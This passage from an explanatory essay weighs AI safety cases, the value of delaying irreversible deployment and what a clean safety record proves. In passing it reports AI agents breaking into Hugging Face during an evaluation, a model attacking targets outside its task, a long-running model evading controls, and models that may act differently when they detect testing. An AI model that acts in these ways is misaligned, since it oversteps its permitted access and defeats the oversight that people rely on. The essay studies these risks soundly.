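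The figures used earlier were a calculated risk of one in a billion and a one in 1,000 chance of an error that hides a risk of one in 100. With these figures, the second part of the sum is ten thousand times as large as the first, so more precise calculations would barely change the total. Even if the calculated risk fell to one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in 100,000.

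A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues group possible flaws into errors of theory, of the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and of calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The Bravo error was in the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to an error of calculation, when one program supplied imperial units to another that used metric.

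Particle colliders have been the main test of these ideas. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about thirty steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

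The collider's safety argument did have a flaw. Part of it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but any observer would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous the collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion survived the correction, which is a reason not to treat every flaw as a likely disaster. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for this chance instead of one in 100, and get a total of about one in a million.

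Independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays should then have produced dangerous ones long ago. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would have destroyed certain dense stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues still wanted more work on the chance of a flaw before the collider started.

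*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the collider's physicists said the black-hole risk was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could justifiably be that confident in an argument about untested physics, even if the calculation was correct.

A flawed argument could overstate a moderate risk as easily as understate it, but when a reported estimate is one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. Some worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there's no known way for this to happen, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster. They also apply the formula to their own work. In their example, even if there is a 90% chance that they're wrong and people should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% would still raise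 an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Nobody has calculated anything like a one in a billion risk for advanced AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against its fatal launch. In both cases, people had to use rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing was also a choice. A small chance of a flaw in the calculation hardly changes an estimated risk of 10%, but it matters a great deal if a developer claims that a model is extremely safe.

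### How a safety case works

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their example limits the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people to one in ten million. By Ord's formula, if a flawed argument would leave a one in 100 yearly chance of such an event, the developer could accept only a one in 100,000 chance that the argument was flawed. No developer has grounds for that much confidence in an argument about an AI model. To meet the limit, a developer would need several independent arguments, or good reasons to think that a flaw would do little harm.

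Their safety case starts with the claim that the model doesn't exceed this limit. Its stated scope covers who may use the model, through what service and with what monitoring. The argument then connects the claim to the evidence. In their example, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer lists the abilities a model would need for each kind of catastrophe, then argues that the list is complete and that the model lacks them. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside red teams and a forecast of how much people might improve the model after release.

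A safety case explains why test results should reassure readers, who would otherwise have to work this out for themselves. A reviewer can then accept every result and still object that the tests left out an ability or were too easy. Buhl and colleagues want someone independent to review the case before it reaches the company's board or a regulator. The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

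As models improve, developers will no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. They will instead have to argue that their safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use those abilities. The second argument depends on tests of behaviour, which could be misleading if the model can tell it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models with dangerous abilities.

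British regulators introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents raised doubts about relying on fixed design rules, which companies could follow without thinking about what else might go wrong. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Critics say that writing or reviewing a good one is so difficult that many give false assurance.

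### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, support safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers have copied only part of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, people begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. In AI, most proposals focus on the decision to release. The developer finishes a model, looks for problems and, if it finds none, calls the model safe.

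They compare this with aircraft. An airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, they want the safety case to explain how the developer chose the training data and methods, what dangers it expected and how it tried to remove them. The case should also describe the remaining risk and name someone responsible for accepting it. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision people have already made.

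They also find weaknesses in particular arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Their main criticism is persuasive, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports it, since the company had to look beyond its release tests to understand the problem. But aircraft engineers can make careful design decisions because they know a great deal about how wings and engines fail, while AI developers often can't say how a change in training will affect a model's goals or when it will follow instructions. AI developers could document every decision honestly and still know too little to judge the finished model. Feakins and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, and expect many of their field's numerical methods to work poorly for AI.

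Irreversible failures also make it harder to apply the usual rule for deciding when a system is safe enough. Under British safety law, companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they can stop when further precautions would cost far more than they were worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe could appear infinite, and suggest that this rule helps. But if the possible loss has no limit, any precaution that makes it less likely would be worth its cost, so someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept and on whose behalf.

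### Danger during training and testing

Testing before deployment can prevent harm only if the harm comes after deployment. Korzekwa thinks too many proposals for regulating AI assume that it does, because this is true of most products. A car with a faulty brake line is no danger to the public until someone drives it on a road. A sufficiently capable AI model might manipulate its developers, or find a weakness in the computers that run it, while it is still in training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release of the models.

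Testers therefore need good reasons to think that the test itself is safe, but making it safer can make it less informative. A model cut off from the internet and given imaginary targets may recognise the artificial setting and behave differently. Giving it real tools and connections will show testers more about what it does in ordinary use, but a mistake could then affect real people. If a model might be able to cause an irreversible failure, testers would need to establish that their containment would hold before finding out how well the model could attack it.

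In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training continues. This addresses Korzekwa's objection, because a developer would have to argue for safety before making a model more capable, even if it never intended to release the model. Such a case is harder to make than one before deployment, because nobody can yet test the model that the next stage of training will produce. The developer would have to test the present version and predict how much it would change. The prediction would be most reliable if training proceeded in small stages and abilities grew smoothly, but a sudden jump in abilities could invalidate the safety case when it was most needed.

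Feakins and colleagues would probably want each stage to update a single safety case for the model's whole life, since they object to separate cases for different parts of development. An outside reviewer would also help, because a developer that has spent a lot on training has a strong reason to approve the next stage. If the developer couldn't make a convincing case, it would have to stop training until it could, and nobody knows how long that might take.

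## The case for waiting when a mistake cannot be undone

A developer that stops training until it has a convincing safety case earns nothing from the next model while it waits, and people who would have used that model go without it. Whether the delay is worth this loss depends on what the developer will know by the end. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land and wildlife, and their reasoning applies to any step that people can postpone but not reverse.

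### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir without knowing how much later generations will value the valley. If it waits and people turn out not to care, it can still build the dam, but if it builds the dam and people turn out to care a great deal, the information comes too late to be useful. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that this difference should make people more reluctant to develop land. A Maxwell School reading list for students summarizes their result as a reason to convert natural resources more slowly when their future value is uncertain. Claude Henry, in a paper on the same problem also published in 1974, called this the irreversibility effect.

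Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for the extra value a choice has because people can still change it later. Even someone who didn't mind risk and cared only about the average result would give up something to keep that option, because later information would let them avoid some of the bad outcomes. But keeping the option open adds nothing if no information is coming or nobody would act on it.

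Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. They also note that technology often moves faster than the law, so a government that does nothing may later be unable to act in time.

### A worked illustration

In this invented example, a new AI system would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case full deployment in either period causes an irreversible loss of 30. The developer can deploy the system fully immediately, wait one period, or spend the first period using it at a tenth of full scale, which is too small to trigger the loss.

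| First period | What the developer learns in time | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | Nothing | 2 − 0.05 × 30 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | Whether the flaw exists | 0.95 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Waiting | Nothing | No deployment | 0 |
| Use at a tenth of full scale | Whether the flaw exists | 0.1 + 0.95 × 1 | 1.05, less the cost of any recoverable failure |
| Use at a tenth of full scale | Nothing | 0.1, then no deployment | 0.1 |

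A developer that has learned nothing by the second period shouldn't deploy, because it would risk an average loss of 1.5 for a single benefit of 1.

The best choice depends on where the information comes from. If laboratory research would find the flaw, waiting is worth almost twice as much as deploying immediately. If only use would find it, a small trial is the best choice and waiting is the worst. If neither would find it, deploying immediately is best. This last result depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 300, deploying immediately would be worth 2 − 15, or −13, and the developer shouldn't deploy at all unless something changed the odds.

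Waiting can be the better choice even if the research might fail. If the research had a 60% chance of settling the question and otherwise taught nothing, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57, still slightly more than deploying at once. False reassurance does more damage than an inconclusive result. Suppose the research always cleared a safe system but also cleared a flawed one a third of the time. Each flawed system it cleared would bring a net loss of 29 (the loss of 30 less the benefit of 1), so waiting would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × ⅓ × 29, or about 0.47, slightly less than deploying at once.

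The small trial looks good partly because it can't cause the loss. But if the flaw is that the system can escape human control, a trial at a tenth of the scale may carry much more than a tenth of the danger. If a flawed system had a one in ten chance of causing the full loss during the trial, the trial's value would fall by 0.05 × 0.1 × 30, or 0.15, to 0.90. Waiting for laboratory research would then be better than the trial if the research could find the flaw, but worse if it couldn't.

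### Whether time or use reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back. For example, secondary schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

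It is best for industries to adopt a new technology slowly at first, and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming, if two assumptions hold. The first is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few industries have adopted the technology, and that each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The second is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

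In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a coming disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. A disaster costs an industry between one and five times its output, and half of the industries that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the switch should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

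Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, and faster growth puts more of the technology's total value far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of that value.

They also find that private firms switch too early, because a firm bears only part of the harm it causes. For example, a social media company might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. They suggest taxing the new technology, or banning it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. But they acknowledge that nobody knows the right numbers to use in their example, and that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk.

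Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that people may learn about the danger only by using the technology. In his model, published in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the chance of discovering a harm rises with use. If a harmful technology is at half of full use, there is a 50% chance that the harm is discovered in the first of two periods.

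In an invented example, full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 26% chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage of 4 per period. In the first period alone, full use loses 0.04 on average (1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04), but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If people can stop using it when it proves harmful, the second period adds a 74% chance of another benefit of 1, which brings the expected total to 0.70. It's therefore worth accepting a small expected loss at first in order to learn.

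If people can't stop, full use is worth −0.08, because they learn the truth but can't act on it. Starting at about half scale is best and is worth roughly 0.14, because it gives them an even chance of discovering a harm while committing them to only half of the damage. So even when use is irreversible, someone who is slightly pessimistic about a technology may have reason to try some of it.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, Gans argues that misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to judge until AI is in real use. That is plausible, since these harms depend on how millions of people respond. But laboratory tests like those of GPT-6 Astra can show whether a model is able to break into computers.

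Neither model fits the worst failures well, because in both, somebody survives the disaster and the damage depends on how widely people use the technology. Gans was mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs and cyberattacks, and treated catastrophic risk as a separate worry about later systems. His argument for moving faster is therefore weakest for an irreversible failure that harms everyone. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate article for general readers, he calls for small experiments while people can still limit the damage, much like the small trial in the illustration.

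### Learning agents that can make fatal mistakes

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design programs that learn by acting. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that no single mistake is too harmful. Most of the algorithms they discuss try essentially every kind of behaviour and see what works. This is reasonable for a program choosing which advertisement to show, because a bad choice does little harm and it can try again with the next visitor, but not if one of the behaviours would cause irreparable harm.

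*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what happens to *asymptotically optimal* agents when some mistakes are fatal. Roughly, an agent is asymptotically optimal if in the long run it does as well as possible in whatever environment it is in. An agent can have this guarantee only if it keeps exploring, because something it has stopped trying might be better than what it is doing now.

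"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment has to try everything, over and over. Every conceivable event therefore eventually happens or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to get itself destroyed, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The paper admits that this is an odd word for a chess program, which never had the ability in the first place.

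The proof has an exception for an agent that knows it will receive nearly the highest possible reward forever, since it would have no reason to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues rule out this case with their No Heaven Assumption, though they say their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it.

An agent's cumulative risk of ruin grows as it explores. If one in every hundred untried actions is fatal, an agent that tries 100 of them has about a 37% chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰⁰). After 500, the chance is below 1%.

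AI developers can accept an agent that does fairly well and leaves some things untried. They don't need one that does as well as possible in every conceivable environment, so the theorem isn't a reason to avoid all experiments. But making the agent better at learning from its mistakes wouldn't protect it from fatal ones.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent can also get information by asking a supervisor for help. A new nurse who doesn't recognise a drug can ask a pharmacist instead of trying a dose on a patient. The nurse will then know the answer if the same drug comes up again, so the questions become less frequent. But if every case is new, the nurse has to keep asking or start guessing.

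Asking a supervisor for help works only if the learner notices that a case is unfamiliar and the supervisor knows the answer. The second condition is hard to meet on the first critical try. A supervisor could stop an AI system from deleting a hospital's records, because people already know what would happen. But nobody has seen what a superintelligent system would do with a real chance to take over, so its developers would have no experienced supervisor to ask. They would have to rely on theory and on lessons from weaker systems, and both take time to develop.

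### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

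Amodei's argument relies on what people would learn during the delay. He thinks some researchers' calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't seriously deceive anyone or attack computers. He compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the illustration, he thinks waiting in 2023 would have been worth about 0 and waiting now is worth much more.

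This is a good reason to prefer a delay now to one three years ago, but it doesn't show that the lessons will be enough. If the models of 2023 were too weak for people to learn from them about the models of 2026, the same may be true of the models of 2026 and those of 2029. Amodei can reply that deception and break-ins have now appeared and researchers can study them directly, whereas in 2023 they mostly had to imagine them. But Yudkowsky would expect some of the worst problems to appear only later.

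Amodei proposes three measures short of stopping: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to go with this plan. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of ability without corresponding improvements in safety, but Amodei didn't say what those levels should be.

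A waiting period ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has learned anything, while the second rule would hold a model back until its developer had made it safer. The second rule fits Arrow and Fisher's argument better, but it works only if regulators can measure safety.

Anthropic has started with a shorter waiting period than Amodei recommends for everyone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company waits 14 days, which he said could increase. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Diario TI reports that Amodei described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Two weeks is long enough to repeat many tests, but shorter than the several weeks OpenAI spent watching its long-running model after restoring access.

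Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. This gap is serious because the option to stop is valuable only if the company would recognise when to use it.

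### What waiting costs

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he's right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay. Those deaths would be permanent, even though society would survive them and could still change course.

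Large benefits can outweigh the value of waiting. If the AI system in the illustration brought a benefit of 2 in each period instead of 1, deploying at once would be worth 4 − 1.5, or 2.5, while waiting and learning the truth would be worth 0.95 × 2, or 1.9. This is a fair objection to long delays over moderate risks, but it is less persuasive when the possible loss is humanity's whole future, including all later cures.

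Restrictions can also do harm beyond the products they cover. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. People may also turn to something more dangerous when a government forbids a trial, as Wildavsky argued.

Another objection is that rivals won't wait. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. That may give them some time, but it also gives the Chinese government a reason to distrust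 the wider agreement he wants.

How much one company reduces the risk by waiting alone depends on whether its system and its rival's would fail for the same reason. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. If the same flaw in their training methods would cause both failures, the risk is 5% whether one company deploys or both do, though a company that waits can still help by finding the flaw and telling its rival. If the two risks are independent, deploying both systems gives a 1 − 0.95² chance of disaster, or about 9.8%, and one company can lower that to 5% by waiting.

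Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expects research to continue but thinks companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce the harm from public misuse but wouldn't prevent a failure that began inside a laboratory.

The last objection is that some lessons come only from use. OpenAI's tests did not reveal how persistent its long-running model was, and the company might not have found out by leaving the model switched off for a year. But a developer can delay its next model while people keep using the current one, which gives everyone more time to find the current model's faults. The developer would still have to run the next model to learn about any new abilities.

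## How much a record without serious failures can show

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, helped supply the formula Hume lacked for judging an unbroken record. After his friend Thomas Bayes died, Price prepared Bayes's essay on probability for the Royal Society, which published it in 1764. The statistician Stephen Stigler credits Price with writing about half of the published paper. Price then used the method against Hume in the last part of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), which *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes as a direct challenge, on grounds of probability, to Hume's *Of Miracles*.

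Price argued that a long run of identical outcomes never rules out an exception, but that people can calculate how strong the evidence is. He imagined someone new to the world watching the sun rise each day. Each sunrise adds a reason to expect the next one, but no number of sunrises makes it certain. He also warned that his calculations assumed complete ignorance at the start, an assumption that matters a great deal.

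By this reasoning, years of safe use can't show that an AI catastrophe is impossible, but they are some evidence that one is unlikely. Working out how strong that evidence is takes a few lines of arithmetic and several assumptions that people often leave unstated.

### Two calculations from a clean record

Suppose a system has done 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, and that the tasks are *exchangeable trials*. This means they are alike enough that their order carries no information, so past tasks can stand in for future ones.

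A record without serious failures can be used to set an upper bound on the failure rate. If each task has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tasks, the upper bound is about 0.3%, because a system with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about how likely the various rates were before the first task.

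Bayes and Price took that further step by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes explained it with balls on a table. Someone rolls a ball, which is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table, and marks the place. They then roll more balls in the same way, and each one that stops short of the mark counts as a failure. If *n* balls produce no failure, the marked ball must have stopped the shortest of all *n* + 1. Each ball had the same chance of being the shortest, so the chance of a clean run is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of a clean run of *n* + *m* balls is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next *m* trials will be clean after *n* clean ones:

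(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1% when *n* is 1,000. But the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 1,001/2,001, or only about 50%. Likewise, a million clean tasks would give about an even chance of another million.

The result depends on the ratio of future use to past use. If a company has a record of a billion harmless conversations and expects ten billion more next year, the formula gives only about a one in eleven chance that all the new ones will be harmless.

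Short records are still very good at ruling out frequent failures. In the British government's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. At that rate, ten runs would include at least one such attack about 97% of the time. Rare failures are harder to rule out, and people hope that a catastrophe would be rare.

For a catastrophe, years may also be a more natural unit to count than conversations. People have used general-purpose chatbots widely for about four years. By the same 95% standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%. Almost everyone thinks the risk has been far lower than that, but mostly because of other evidence, such as how little the early models could do.

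### How much the answer depends on prior beliefs

Now suppose that someone starts by giving a 10% chance to the idea that the system cannot fail in this way at all, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the failure rates. A system that cannot fail is certain to produce 1,000 clean tasks. Otherwise the chance of such a record is only 1/1,001. After seeing the record, this person should raise the probability that the system cannot fail from 10% to

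0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,001), or about 99%.

The chance of any failure in the next 1,000 tasks is then about 0.9% × 50%, or 0.45%, compared with 50% without the 10%. The record is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what the person believed beforehand.

The result also depends on how the other 90% of the probability is spread across failure rates. An even spread puts nine-tenths of it on rates above 10%, which 1,000 clean tasks rule out almost completely. A failure rate of about one in 700 is more worrying, because a system with that rate has a 24% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure and a 76% chance of failing during the next 1,000. If the whole 90% were assigned to that rate, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 tasks, after 1,000 clean ones, would be 52%.

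Since people rarely have good grounds for choosing one spread over another, some statisticians use *conservative Bayesian inference*. They state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then work out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to self-driving vehicles. The last column of the table follows the paper's method.

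| Prior chance that the system cannot fail | Chance of failure in the next 1,000 tasks, with the remaining probability spread evenly | Chance of failure in the next 1,000 tasks, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.45% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.006% | 2.6% |

If *P* is the prior chance that the system cannot fail, the worst-case chance of a failure during a further run as long as the record is (1 − √*P*)/(1 + √*P*). This doesn't depend on the record's length, so a million clean tasks give no more worst-case confidence about the next million than 1,000 give about the next 1,000.

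Anyone who is reassured by a system's clean record is also relying on a prior belief about its failure rate, whether or not they mention it, and so is anyone who isn't reassured. If the failure rate might well be one in a million, 1,000 clean tasks should hardly change anybody's mind, because a system with that rate would produce such a record 99.9% of the time.

### Why testing can't establish a very low failure rate

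Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

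They found that an observer with no prior belief would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. Prior belief can shorten the wait, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must start out believing the system is roughly that reliable. An organisation's good history doesn't help much either. If its methods have produced eight highly reliable systems out of eight, the same formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be one too, which is far too weak to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

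In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure in testing. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

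Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and repairing them prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a military command system, where nearly twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures.

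Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles only one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. AI developers can likewise run simulated tasks much faster than real ones, which helps if the simulations are realistic enough.

Self-driving cars made the problem familiar outside aviation. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that about one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that companies would need millions of miles, perhaps billions, to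 demonstrate their cars' reliability, and would have to find other methods. RAND adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

Prior knowledge reduces the mileage needed, but the requirement can still be large. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, by Zhao, Robu and colleagues, combines prior knowledge with evidence from road testing. Bishop and colleagues report that a company already 90% confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles without a death.

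Targets for AI can be even stricter. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is a one in ten million chance of disaster per year, and a clean record alone would have to last about 30 million years to show that the risk is that low.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to avoid needing such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so anyone who wanted more safety than that had to add a separate safeguard. They warned that safeguards can fail together. For example, programs written by different teams for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The equivalent for AI is to ensure that no single model's failure can be irreversible, as Carlsmith recommends, without relying on safeguards that are themselves models with the same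 flaws.

### Extending a clean record in stages

Bishop and colleagues try to show how much longer people can run a vehicle before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They call this period the *confidence horizon*, and it gets longer as safe operation accumulates. This is a more modest goal than showing that the vehicle is safe for its whole lifetime.

In one example, the operators begin with 92% confidence that a vehicle's self-driving system has no fault that could cause an accident, and they want to be 95% sure of avoiding one. Under the worst-case method, they can then plan for five times as much driving as they have already done safely. If the number of vehicles stays the same, a year without an accident supports five more years of driving.

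A growing fleet covers that driving sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about 1.45 (√6 − 1) more years. Bishop and colleagues also consider a two-year trial of five vehicles. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the confidence horizon drops to 10 months. If production runs at three a month for the first year and then rises to ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

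AI companies could use this reasoning to quantify iterative deployment and decide how fast to widen access. OpenAI saw no serious evasion for several weeks after it restored limited access to its long-running model. If it had then doubled the amount of use, those weeks would have supported the same confidence for only half as long a period ahead.

But the operators in the example start with 92% confidence, which has to come from design, checking and earlier tests. Such confidence is often misplaced. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Both came from expensive programmes that had checked them thoroughly.

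A 5% chance of an accident may be acceptable for a few vehicles in a mine, but not for a failure that nobody can undo. To be 99% sure that a system will run without failure for another period as long as its clean record, operators need to start out about 96% confident that it cannot fail. When the initial doubt is small, a clean record reduces the worst-case risk over the next equal period to about a quarter of that doubt. For someone who starts out 99% sure that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe, the worst-case risk therefore falls to about 0.25%. Over a period a hundred times as long as the record, it stays close to the original 1%.

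Bishop and colleagues say that under their method, a single accident would completely undermine confidence. They consider this reasonable early in a vehicle's life. After an accident, the company would have to look for the fault and begin a new record.

### When past trials stop resembling future ones

Everything so far assumes that the trials are exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable is in effect assuming that each has the same unknown chance of failure. If that chance changes, the formulas still produce a number, but it describes the old conditions.

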